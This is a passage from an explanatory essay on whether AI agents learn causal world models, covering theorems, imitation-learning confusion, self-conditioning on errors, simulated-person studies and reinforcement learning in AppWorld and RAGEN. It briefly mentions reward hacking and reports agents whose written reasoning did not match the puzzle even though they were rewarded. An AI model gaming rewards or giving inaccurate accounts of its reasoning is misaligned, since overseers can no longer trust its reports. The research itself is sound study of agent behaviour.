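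In the simplest example there, the decision influences a variable B, and the observer wants to know whether B influences A, another variable that the score depends on. The observer sets B from outside and then uses mixtures as before. When B is set to 0, the best decision switches at q = 5/7, and the observer can calculate from this that A is 0 in 70% of cases. When B is set to 1, A is 0 in 10% of cases, so B is a cause of A.

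The algorithm needs a complete list of the variables, the exact formula for the score, and the optimal policy under every mixture of local interventions. It must also be given the variables that the decision changes directly, and with what probabilities. In the example, it recovers how B affects A, but someone has to supply how the decision affects B. For a repair agent, this could mean that someone supplies the immediate effects of a restart and the algorithm recovers only what those effects lead to. That is a major limitation if the question is whether the agent knows what its own actions do.

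Tasks with many steps require a weaker assumption. Ceriscioli and Mohan treat the agent's previous action as an ordinary variable, so the algorithm can recover how that action changed the next state. Only the effects that occur within the same step have to be known in advance. But the policies must be optimal for the current step's reward, whereas an agent that plans ahead will sometimes accept a lower reward now for a higher one later.

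They also allow for several decision-makers in the same environment, and show that one robust agent can be enough to recover the whole causal model, as long as the others follow fixed policies. The web shop's staff wouldn't meet this condition, because they change how they complain once they get to know the agent.

In the workshop paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan illustrate the algorithm with worked examples of a few variables each, and say they are extending it to agents with some regret. The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. For twenty yes-or-no variables, one term in the running-time formula is about 9 × 10¹⁵. Nobody could therefore use the algorithm in this form to check what a large agent has learned, although this doesn't weaken the theorem.

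A model recovered in this way may also be valid only for a certain period. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of an agent that controls a farm's irrigation. In the rainy season the soil is already saturated, so an observer who applied the algorithm to two rainy days would conclude that irrigation does not affect soil moisture.

### New tasks and changed environments

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment the same and vary the goal. Their agent sees the complete state of the environment, and its actions change that state with fixed probabilities. Every state must be reachable from every other state, which rules out an environment where the agent can permanently destroy a database.

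A goal in this setting is a sequence of conditions to meet in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may either carry out all the steps of a repair or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of conditions in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal up to this depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that the agent's policy then determines the probability P of every transition from one state to another, with an error of at most

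√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof again relies on finding the point where the agent's choice switches. An observer could ask the agent to restart the service a hundred times from the same faulty state, and to commit beforehand to either at most k recoveries or more than k. If a restart works 30% of the time, an optimal agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 29 and "at most k" from 30 onwards. The observer can therefore infer the 30% success rate from the agent's choices, without asking it for a probability.

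If the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on all goals up to a depth of 101, the error for a transition with a probability of 30% is at most seven percentage points. If it achieves only half of the best possible rate, the limit rises to nine points, so even a fairly unreliable agent must know a lot about its environment if it can handle long goals. The limit is less informative for rare events. If 1% of restarts jam the order queue, the limit for the first agent is 1.5 points, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent could meet the standard without having learned that restarts ever jam the queue.

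Richens and colleagues also show that recovering a world model from an agent's policy requires goals that extend beyond the next state. Even if an agent is optimal for every goal that concerns only the next state, its policy gives no useful limits on the transition probabilities. In their experiments, the recovered models became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. The method could recover accurate models even from agents that strongly violated the theorem's assumptions about competence.

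Transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal in the same environment, and they include the effects of the agent's own actions. They don't show how the variables within a state influence one another at the same moment. Suppose that after a rollback, the memory is full and the pages are slow half the time, and neither is true the other half. Full memory may slow the pages, slow pages may make requests pile up and fill the memory, or a surge in traffic may cause both. All three explanations give the same transition probabilities.

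Now a technician installs so much memory that it never fills up. If full memory was slowing down the pages, they will always be fast after a rollback, and the agent can switch off the spare server. If either of the other explanations is right, the pages will still be slow half the time. The agent was competent at thousands of goals in the old shop, but it can't tell from that which outcome to expect.

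This is the difference between a *task shift*, where the goal changes, and an *environment shift*, where the mechanisms change. Theorem 3 shows that a causal model is enough to handle both. An agent that is robust to every environment shift for a single goal therefore contains the information needed for other goals in the same environment, although someone would still have to work out the new policies. The example with the extra memory shows that the reverse isn't true. So an agent's results on a thousand new tasks in one sandbox may be weak evidence of how it would do on a familiar task after the sandbox has changed.

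### How far behaviour in one environment predicts behaviour in another

People who test an agent usually see it in only a few environments. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate what an observer can predict after watching an agent in just one. They assume that the agent has a model of the world, chooses whatever that model rates as best, and is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the observed environment. They consider this last assumption plausible for an agent trained there by reinforcement learning.

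In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and a patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. The first four rows of the table give the results of both treatments, which the AI has learned exactly. The last two rows give the predictions of two causal models for patients who also take a second drug, which makes everyone's blood pressure healthy.

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
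|---|---|---|
| Healthy blood pressure, good outcome | 20% | 40% |
| Healthy blood pressure, bad outcome | 20% | 0% |
| Unhealthy blood pressure, good outcome | 20% | 20% |
| Unhealthy blood pressure, bad outcome | 40% | 40% |
| Good outcome with the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Good outcome with the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit the results exactly, but they recommend different treatments for patients on the second drug. They can differ because 60% of the original patients had unhealthy blood pressure, and nobody has seen how those patients would respond to either treatment if their blood pressure were healthy. The patients whose blood pressure was already healthy give treatment 1 an advantage of 20 percentage points. The other 60% could add anything between −60 and +60 points, so the total advantage could be anywhere from −40 to +80 points, and the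 observer can't predict which treatment the AI will choose.

Suppose the first model is true and the AI has learned the second. It made no mistakes in the original environment, where it always gave treatment 1. For patients on the second drug, it switches to treatment 0, and 20% of them have a good outcome instead of 80%. An agent with zero regret in training can therefore have a regret of 60 percentage points after a single change, even if someone tells it exactly what changed.

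Bellot and colleagues also prove when an observer can rule out a decision. In this simple case, the observed advantage of the other decision has to be larger than the share of patients whose response is unknown. Here the advantage is 20 points and the unknown share is 60%, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If 90% of the original patients had had healthy blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the advantage would have been 45 points and the unknown share only 10%, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0. Behaviour in one environment is therefore a better guide to behaviour in a changed environment if the new conditions were already common in the old one.

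When the condition fails, there are always two models that fit everything the observer has seen but lead to different choices. The observer in Richens and Everitt's proof can do much better because it sees the agent's choices under every possible change.

The AI's own training data have the same gap. Richens and Everitt note that training an agent for reward across many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but that the agent can't learn a causal model that its data don't determine. The medical AI would need results from patients whose blood pressure somebody had changed, or a textbook that explains how blood pressure affects the two treatments.

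## Experiments with models trained only on recorded behaviour or text

An imitator can go wrong even when its data show everything the expert used. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two networks that learn to drive from video. The first network's video includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, while the second's has the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded braking well, but the first drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on. The second has to base its braking on pedestrians, as the driver did.

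A model can predict a driver's braking very accurately from the brake light alone. Suppose the driver brakes once every 200 pictures and holds the brake for 20 of them. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on only two of the 200, when braking starts and when it ends, so it's right 99% of the time. But a car that follows this rule sets off with the light off and never brakes, because the light comes on only when the car is already braking.

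De Haan and colleagues tested this in five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, making a one-legged figure hop, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations, but also gave some of them the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks predicted unseen expert actions almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, the networks without the extra information approached the expert's score, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the networks given the number predicted the expert's moves better but played worse.

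They also cite results by another group, who trained networks to drive in the video game GTA V with and without a record of the car's recent path:

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the Atari games, because a recent path contains more than the previous action and the number of collisions varied a lot. But the pattern is the same, which is a reason to be wary of judging an imitator by how well it predicts recordings.

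To solve this problem, de Haan and colleagues first train a single network to work with any selection of its inputs. They switch inputs off at random during training and tell the network which ones are on. With 30 inputs there are about a billion selections. The network then plays the game with different selections, and a regression on the total scores estimates how much each input helps. In the hill and hopping tasks, a few dozen attempts were enough to find the true causes and discard the previous action. In Pong and UpNDown, the score rose to that of a comparable network that had never seen the number.

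The candidate policies came from the recordings, but the choice between them depended on the results of acting. The method also needs each input to represent a single quantity. Results got worse when the researchers scrambled the hill task's inputs so that each mixed several quantities. They tested the method only in fairly simple settings, with a misleading feature they had added themselves.

### What more data and larger models can correct

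In the braking example, the recordings do show whether to brake for the pedestrian or the light. Each time the driver starts to brake, the pedestrian is already in view and the light is still off, so a network that watches for pedestrians gets the picture right and one that copies the light gets it wrong. But at ten pictures a second, an hour of driving contains 36,000 pictures, and braking starts in only 180 of them.

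*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the "copycat problem", in which imitators copy the previous action. Its method can work from recordings alone partly because the researchers already know which feature is misleading. Nobody has a list of the misleading features in a language model's training text.

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, study whether scaling up imitation learning makes the resulting policies more causal. They released more than 8,300 hours of recordings of people playing video games, along with imitation models that play a variety of 3D games at a level competitive with people. In a toy problem, more data and deeper networks produced more causal policies, at least for some types of causal reasoning. They found a similar trend in game-playing models of up to 1.2 billion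 parameters as they increased model size, depth and the number of training steps.

The trend towards more causal policies in larger models counts against the view that scale never reduces causal confusion. It also fits Pietsch's argument that training will drop a misleading feature if the real cause is also in the data. It seems plausible that size helps, because a small network may learn to detect a light more easily than to recognise a pedestrian. But neither the trend nor good play in familiar games shows how much confusion remains in the largest model. The trend is also weak evidence about causes that never appear on the screen.

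### Learning to experiment from someone else's experiments

Recordings can also show people finding out what causes what. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask whether an agent could learn to be a scientist by reading about past experiments, and then carry out successful new ones. Their agents learn only from records but can act during testing.

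The main test is a game with five variables, A to E. The causal links between them, and the strengths of those links, change from game to game. A variable's value is a weighted sum of the values of its direct causes plus some noise, and negative results shrink to a fifth of their size. The player first gets five moves to experiment. Each move sets one variable to 4 or −4, and the player sees all the values before and after. The player then learns which variable is the target, and scores according to how high it is after the next moves.

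The expert in the records always starts with a randomly chosen variable and goes through all five in order, setting each to 4 or −4 at random. The expert then works out the best move from the results. The agent, a transformer, learns to predict the expert's actions and never acts itself during training.

Lampinen and colleagues designed the training games so that D never affected E, even indirectly, although the two could still be correlated because something else affected both. In the test games, D was the strongest influence on E, and in the hardest of them, setting D was the best way to raise E. The network had a separate input and action for each variable, so its design would not automatically transfer what it had learned about A and E to D and E.

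The researchers compared the agent's choices with four simpler rules. One repeats the experiment that gave the highest value of the target. Another picks the variable that changed the target most, and reverses the sign if the target fell. The other two use correlations among the values seen so far, and only one of them controls for the remaining variables.

Picking the variable that produced the largest change can fail. Suppose that E rises by 1 for each point of D and by 0.5 for each point of C, everything starts at zero, and there's no noise. The player tries D at −4 and C at 4. The first experiment would take E to −4, but this shrinks to −0.8. The second takes E to 2. C made the bigger difference, so the rule sets C to 4 again and gets 2, although setting D to 4 would have given 4. To find the better choice, the player has to work out the strength of D's influence from the shrunken result.

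The agent scored close to the maximum in all the tests, including those where E depended on D. Its choices matched the expert's significantly better than they matched any of the four rules. It needed to run its own experiments to do this. Agents that had no experimental phase in training or testing did much worse, and agents that could only watch the variables change, without setting any, did slightly better than those with no experimental phase.

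Variety in the training games also mattered. They included 1,277 different causal structures. With 428, the agent could still handle some new structures, but with 195 it did poorly and increasingly overfitted as training went on. Another version had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered in each game. The agent learned to test each marked variable once and none of the others, even when that combination had never been marked in training.

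This success is partly due to how the records were produced. The expert chose her experiments by a fixed scheme and a random draw, so no hidden fact influenced them. Her final move depended on the results, which the agent could also see. The records therefore meet Schulte and Poupart's condition for learning from another agent's actions, but most real logs do not.

### What explanations add

Lampinen and colleagues also used a game in which the agent sees images of objects that differ in colour, shape and texture. Only one of these features counts in each game, and the agent earns a reward for picking up an object that is unique in that feature. In three practice rounds, it can use a magic wand to make an object unique in, say, colour, then pick it up to see whether it earns a reward. In the final round there is no wand, and each object is unique in a different feature. The agent learned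 much better when it was also trained to predict written explanations, such as that an object was correct because of its unique shape.

Explanations had a more striking effect in a version without experiments. In the records for that version, every rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards did not show which feature mattered. The researchers then tested the agents with objects that were each unique in only one feature. Agents chose by shape if they had learned to predict explanations about shape, and by texture if the explanations had been about texture.

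An explanation can identify a cause that the recorded behaviour doesn't reveal, as an engineer's note about the memory graph would. But the agent hasn't discovered anything here. The rewards fitted each explanation equally well, so a false one would presumably have guided the agent just as effectively.

The last experiment used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The researchers described the objects in words and put four complete sample games in the prompt. Only two of the three features ever mattered in these samples, and the model was tested on a game in which the third feature mattered. Chinchilla could handle the new feature if the samples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and was most reliable with both. Without either, it had some success with the familiar features but didn't apply the method to the new one. With explanations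 and reasoning, it also did far better than chance when the final round had an unexpected fourth object.

Chinchilla had a good deal of help, though. For each condition, the researchers wrote ten prompts and kept the one that worked best on 20 games with familiar features. The expert in the samples always tested colour, then shape, then texture. When the researchers replaced her with an expert who stopped experimenting once she had found the answer, Chinchilla did worse. Its performance dropped drastically when texture was the new feature, because none of the samples then showed anyone testing texture. Chinchilla mainly generalised how to use the result of an experiment, after seeing the same experiment done several times with a different result.

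The results of Lampinen and colleagues show that a model trained on records can do more than repeat the causal facts in them. However, their causal systems are small, contain no feedback loops and allow only a few kinds of experiment. They still regard hidden common causes as a challenge for any learner, and they expect agents trained further by acting to develop generally more robust strategies.

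### What a model's own mistakes do to its next steps

These games last a few dozen steps at most. An agent on a long job works from a history full of its own output, including its mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measures how this affects performance on a task that requires no planning or discovery. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At every turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

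All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. If they had stayed 99% accurate on each turn, they would have had an even chance of completing about 69 turns without a mistake. But Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, had less than an even chance of reaching turn 15.

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the total should be 40 but the model has written 50, adding 7 and writing 57 is correct. So the decline means that the models were getting worse at adding the next number. This could be because the history was getting longer, or because it contained more mistakes.

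To separate the effect of length from the effect of past errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones whose error rate ranged from zero to high, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, larger models did better. The largest, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect, so length alone did little harm to them. But accuracy fell as the error rate rose, even in larger models. The researchers call this effect *self-conditioning*.

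By contrast, the Qwen3 "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that RL had trained them to answer correctly, not just to continue the text. Another is that the set-up removed their earlier reasoning from the history, so they approached each turn afresh. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Asking other models to reason step by step didn't stop earlier errors from lowering their accuracy. Asking them to check their earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because the checking filled up the context.

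Showing the model only its most recent turns helped considerably. This is safe in this task because the model needs only the last total from earlier turns. But a repair agent shown only its last five commands might have no record of having switched off the backups.

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of agents in more realistic tests. They estimate that something similar happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks). They acknowledge that it's hard to judge objectively which steps in these tasks are correct. An agent may also repeat a failed action because it can't find a better one, so these percentages are rough.

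An overall score for each turn can hide which part of the task is failing. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, therefore gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a 400-step task and scored its parts separately. For each record, the model had to write a counter that went up by one, add two numbers, and say whether it had seen the record's code before. In 20 runs, the model never got the counter wrong, and its errors in the sums stayed at roughly 0.4% per step. But it mistook new codes for old ones more often later in the task, once in 3,860 cases before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 afterwards.

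Mistakes in the history can't explain all of this. When Serval looked only at steps with no earlier error of any kind, recognition still got worse after step 200, though the comparison rests on five late errors on each of two machines. By then the model had more codes to remember, some of which had appeared hundreds of steps earlier.

The counter was reliable but easily disrupted. It went wrong in all 20 runs when a block of irrelevant text preceded every record. Serval also changed one of the model's past lines so that the counter was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message began with the true count, the model recovered within two steps.

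That reminder also counteracted the irrelevant text. Over 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text alone, in 19 with a neutral sentence of the same length added, and in none with the reminder added. A single reminder after the first error was much less dependable. The experiments cover one artificial task and one family of models, and the true count came from the experimenter's program. Still, developers can often do something similar by having ordinary software keep the count and show it to the model at each step.

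### Is this self-delusion?

Self-delusion, as Ortega and colleagues define it, requires a fact that the expert knew and the model doesn't. The lookup task has no such fact, because the dictionary and all the words are in the prompt. A counter that continues from a wrong number isn't a clear case either, because the model is following the instruction to carry the number forward.

But predicting a long text does depend on a hidden fact, namely how careful its author is. Suppose half of the sums in the training text come from careful writers, who get 1% of lines wrong, and half from careless ones, who get 20% wrong. After ten correct lines, the chance of an error in the next line is 3%. After nine correct lines and one wrong one, the author is probably careless, and the chance rises to 15%. That is the right prediction for somebody else's text. If the model wrote the ten lines itself and the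 error was a slip, continuing at the careless writer's error rate is the same kind of mistake as opening a box and concluding that the prize must be in it.

Sinha and colleagues suggest a similar explanation without the hidden author. Models learn from examples in the prompt, so a few correct samples help them, and a history full of errors gives them bad examples to learn from. The two explanations make the same prediction for the experiments so far. Presenting the same errors clearly labelled as another person's work could distinguish them. If the model's accuracy fell just as much, that would suggest it imitates whatever is in the prompt, rather than specifically misreading its own actions. For now, Sinha and colleagues' simpler explanation is enough to account for these results, and the small padlock experiment by Douglas and colleagues remains more direct evidence of self-delusion.

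If bad examples are the problem, removing or correcting them helps. But if the model treats its own guesses as facts, a confident wrong guess can still mislead it, even in an otherwise clean history.

### Experiments on simulated people

Researchers and companies increasingly use language models in place of people in experiments. They describe a person in the prompt, present one of two products or policies, and ask for a reaction. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue that this is closer to an observational study than to the controlled trial it resembles, because changing the treatment in the prompt also changes who the simulated person is, even though the description stays the same.

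In their example, a language model simulates a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two automated health coaches. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and the model may infer that the man is a serious athlete. The other speaks more generally, and the model simulates a less active man. If the simulated man likes the second coach better, the reason may be the coach or the difference in how active he is.

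This can mislead badly. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the men are athletes and that athletes are harder to please.

| | Technical coach | General coach |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied athletes | 50% | 40% |
| Satisfied other men | 80% | 70% |
| Satisfied in a real trial | 65% | 55% |
| Share of athletes the model infers | 80% | 20% |
| Satisfied in the simulation | 56% | 64% |

The technical coach is better for everyone, but the general one does better in the simulation. Let L be the description in the prompt, A the treatment, X the traits that the description leaves open and Y the reaction. A real trial averages Y over P(X | L), which is the same for both coaches. The model averages Y over P(X | A, L), because different people end up in different conversations in the text it learned from. The same problem occurs in the headache diary, with the severity of the pain in place of the athlete's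 training.

Lin and colleagues detect the problem by asking the simulated person about traits that the treatment couldn't affect, such as race. In a real trial, the answers would have the same distribution in both groups, apart from chance. They measure the gap between the simulated groups by adding up the absolute differences in the probability of each answer and halving the sum. If the question is whether the man was an athlete before he met the coach, the gap in the example is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. They found evidence of such shifts in several major families of open and proprietary models.

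Lin and colleagues try to reduce the bias by fixing more of the simulated person's traits in advance. They ask the simulated person about a trait after each of the two treatments, pick one of the answers at random, and add it to the person's description for both treatments. In the example, half of the men would then be athletes whichever coach they meet, and the simulation would show the true advantage of ten points if the model stuck to the description. Adding traits that bear directly on the treatment and the reaction reduced the bias substantially, while adding less relevant ones helped inconsistently and sometimes made it worse. They also warn that putting a trait in a prompt only approximates holding it constant.

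The same problem could affect an agent that predicts the results of its options before it picks one. A model trained on the web shop's logs may predict the result of a restart as if the shop had the memory leak that led the engineers to order one, and so greatly overestimate how often the shop would recover.

The agents that Lampinen and colleagues trained had learned from records how to experiment, but they got their results from the game. A model that generates the results itself only gets back the correlations in its training text, however well it designs the experiment. A repair agent therefore needs to get its results from the shop or a copy of it.

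It's less clear when a model will choose to experiment without being shown how. Chinchilla had four worked examples in its prompt, and the game-playing agents had a phase reserved for experiments, with no penalty or risk of harm. On the live shop, an experiment takes time and may break something, so the agent also has to judge whether the answer is worth it. A model can learn that judgement from records only if they include what the experts thought they might gain or lose by experimenting.

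## Experiments with models trained on the results of their own actions

If the repair agent practises in a sandbox and then fixes more faults than a model trained on the engineers' logs, it may have learned what restarts and rollbacks do. Or it may have learned the interface and stopped wasting attempts on commands that don't exist. Or practice may have taught it to use something it already knew from pretraining, such as the advice to list running jobs before a restart.

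Each of these would raise the agent's score in the sandbox, but they carry over differently to other systems. An agent that has only got used to the interface loses its advantage when someone renames the commands. An agent that has learned what the commands do can predict the effect of a new combination. A habit of checking first helps in almost any system, even where the commands do something different. Most experiments measure only the total gain, so the choice of baseline matters.

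### Trying alternatives to the expert's action

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from records of an expert's actions. In each recorded situation, the model proposes several actions the expert didn't take. The researchers carry out each one and store what happens next, such as the error message after an invalid date, without scoring it. The model chose these actions from what it could see, so they count as experiments in a way that the expert's actions may not.

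The researchers use the results in two ways. In *implicit world modelling*, the model learns to predict the text of the next situation from the current situation and an action. It then trains on the expert's actions as usual. The same network predicts situations and chooses actions, so what it learned about the environment can influence its choices.

In *self-reflection*, the model sees what followed the expert's action and what followed one of its own alternatives, and explains why the expert's was better. For example, a customer wants to spend at most $20 on a shirt, and the expert picks a blue one for $15 while the model proposes a red one for $30. The model then learns to write this explanation, followed by the expert's action, when given only the original situation.

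These are the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

| | Imitation | Predicting next states | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ALFWorld, out of domain | 63.3 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| BFCLv3, out of domain | 6.7 | 7.6 | 8.0 |

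Both methods beat imitation on all eight benchmarks for all three models tested, which had three to eight billion parameters. On the unfamiliar household tasks, the score of the model trained by imitation fell by 17 points, while the score of the model trained to predict next states fell by only eight. But the gains didn't always carry over. In the out-of-domain version of BFCLv3, where functions or arguments are missing or the context is very long, the 8B model gained about one point. It already scored 6.2% without any of this training.

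Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations alone would help. They had the model explain the expert's actions without seeing the results of any alternatives, then trained it on those explanations. It scored 25.0% on WebShop and 74.2% on ALFWorld, below plain imitation, so writing more reasoning doesn't by itself explain the gain from self-reflection. They also trained the model to make the expert's actions more likely than its own alternatives, again without showing the results. It reached 53.1% on WebShop and 82.8% on ALFWorld before the training collapsed, so seeing the results seems to add something to knowing which action the expert preferred.

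This is good evidence that the consequences of actions contain useful information, but it doesn't show whether the model learned general facts about how things work or the quirks of particular sites. Learning that a booking form rejects past dates is causal knowledge, while learning which date format the form accepts is closer to familiarity with the interface. The model may learn both from the same error message.

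The alternatives also branch off only from situations that the expert reached. The data therefore cover what follows a single departure from her path, but not ten in a row, as DAgger's data would. Self-reflection assumes that the expert's action was better, which isn't always true. Self-reflection worked best with two to four alternatives per situation, partly because larger sets sometimes contained other actions that would have succeeded, while predicting next states kept improving with more alternatives.

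On three benchmarks, the researchers then continued training with RL, using the same settings for each starting method. After RL, models that had started with early experience performed better than those that had started with imitation. Models that went straight to RL without either did worst, and their training was unstable.

### Reinforcement learning in a world of apps

AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including email, payments and a phone, which an agent operates by writing Python code. In one task, Alice and Bob have texted the user how much the user owes them for a trip. The agent has to find the messages, notice that there are two Alices, and pay the right people the right amounts.

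*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) trains a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 72 such tasks. The model attempts each task six times. Software then checks, for instance, whether the payment went through and whether anything else changed, and the reward is the share of checks passed. These checks make some forms of reward hacking harder.

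Training compares each attempt's score with the average score of the other five. An attempt that passes 90% of the checks when the others average 50% gets a weight of +0.4, so the actions in it become more likely. All six attempts start from the same task, so an easy task doesn't give every action a high weight. The same attempts can be used for several updates, as long as the new policy isn't too different from the one that produced them.

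The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The harder test includes apps that the model never used in training.

| | Normal test | Harder test with new apps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B before training | 39.2 | 21.0 |
| Imitating solution code | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Imitating its own successes, one round | 47.9 | 26.4 |
| Imitating its own successes, many rounds | 58.3 | 32.8 |
| RL | 71.3 | 45.7 |
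| OpenAI o1, without training on AppWorld | 61.9 | 36.7 |

Some of the 65-point gap between RL (71.3%) and imitation (6.2%) must come from damage done by training the model to imitate the solutions, since it did much better before that training. The damage may have occurred because a finished program doesn't show how its author found out which functions to use. A model that imitates it may then call functions without looking them up, like a model that was trained on the engineers' logs and never checks the memory graph.

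Training the model to imitate its own successes is the more informative comparison. The data again come from the model's own actions, but only from attempts that passed every check. Repeating this training, which is close to the retraining that Douglas and colleagues analysed, closes about 60% of the gap between the untrained model and RL on the normal test. RL, which also learns from partial successes and failures, scores 13 points higher on both tests.

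Chen and colleagues counted how the model's behaviour changed on a separate set of tasks:

| | Before | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up documentation, per attempt | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Uses "assume" or a related word, per attempt | 0.68 | 0.024 |
| Mentions a "dummy" value, per attempt | 0.18 | 0.029 |
| Gives up after a failed call | 23% | 7.6% |
| Errors when running code, per turn | 0.23 | 0.082 |

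In one task, the agent had to remind the user's roommates about unpaid requests. The untrained model assumed that the roommates were the user's friends in the payment app and reminded the wrong people. The model trained with RL searched the phone's contacts instead. Ortega and colleagues worried about models that treat a guess as a finding. In this task, RL seems to have made the model guess less often.

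Much of the improvement seems to come from the model making better use of what it already knew how to do. Before training, it could read documentation but did so inconsistently. Better use of existing skills would also explain why it improved on unfamiliar apps, whose functions it can't have learned. But those apps run in the same simulation, with the same way of finding documentation and running code, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with AppWorld.

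The trained agent was also less dependable than one would expect from the 71.3%. AppWorld has three variants of each task, and the agent completed all three for 53.6% of the normal tasks and 26.6% of the harder ones. AppWorld has no temporary outages, ambiguous requests, scams, or customer service staff who might react to the agent.

### When practice makes the agent repeat itself

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained much smaller models with RL and found that practice can also make an agent worse. Models with half a billion parameters learned three simple games: a choice between two options with uncertain payoffs, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and FrozenLake (crossing slippery ice). A model with three billion parameters learned to shop on WebShop. The reward was the total for the whole attempt. Most of the comparisons are between versions of RL rather than between RL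 and imitation.

Training went well on WebShop, but in the simple games, success often rose at first and then collapsed. The models' early answers contained varied reasoning, while later ones repeated the same phrases and led to the same actions. Wang and colleagues call this the *Echo Trap*.

One of the algorithms they used, GRPO, shows how repetition can starve an agent of information. It gives each attempt a weight of

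(reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group,

where a group consists of attempts from the same starting point. If eight of 16 attempts succeed, the successes get a weight of +1 and the failures −1. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the group teaches nothing. A policy that always does the same thing will produce more and more such groups. Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate rare results. With 15 successes, the single failure gets a weight of −3.9. Chen and colleagues' agent reached 71.3% in AppWorld without this division, against 61.9% with it.

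A drop in the variation of rewards gives some warning of a collapse. In one FrozenLake run with PPO, another training algorithm, this variation fell sharply around update 40, but the average reward didn't collapse until about update 90. Collapses usually came with a sudden jump in the size of the updates, and the models rarely recovered.

To prevent this, Wang and colleagues trained only on the starting points where the agent's results varied most. In FrozenLake, dropping the least varied quarter delayed the collapse from update 100 to 140, and dropping half avoided it. They also changed how far a single update could move the policy. The stabilised version still had trouble with some games, but it collapsed later and reached higher scores. Agents also learned faster and did better in unfamiliar games when each update used new attempts instead of reusing old ones five or ten times.

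On-policy data are therefore only as varied as the policy that generates them. Chen and colleagues' larger agent continued to vary its actions. It succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts at one AppWorld task, and 94 of those successes used a sequence of calls that no other attempt used.

The games also allow some cleaner tests of transfer. In the best of several set-ups, a model trained on Sokoban solved 33.6% of ordinary puzzles and 31.6% of puzzles that used new symbols, so it hadn't simply memorised the original ones. It solved only 6.6% of larger puzzles, although those may just be harder.

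In the game with two options, each option is named after a profession. The models were trained with a teacher and an engineer, where the engineer was the riskier choice with the higher reward. When tested with a librarian and a trader, where the trader was the riskier choice, they succeeded every time. Their success rate fell to 67.6% when the payoffs contradicted what the names suggest. The models had evidently relied partly on what they learned in pretraining from text about traders and librarians.

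The models' written reasoning didn't develop as hoped. In Sokoban, it shrank from 307 tokens to about 90 over 200 updates. Some answers earned a reward even though their reasoning didn't match the puzzle at all, because the reward depended only on the result. So an agent can learn to succeed without learning to describe the situation correctly.

### Knowing what to do and doing it

If a model fails to use knowledge it gained in pretraining, practice might help without teaching it anything new about the world. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with Google's Gemma 2 models, which had 50 presses to find the button with the highest reward among several.

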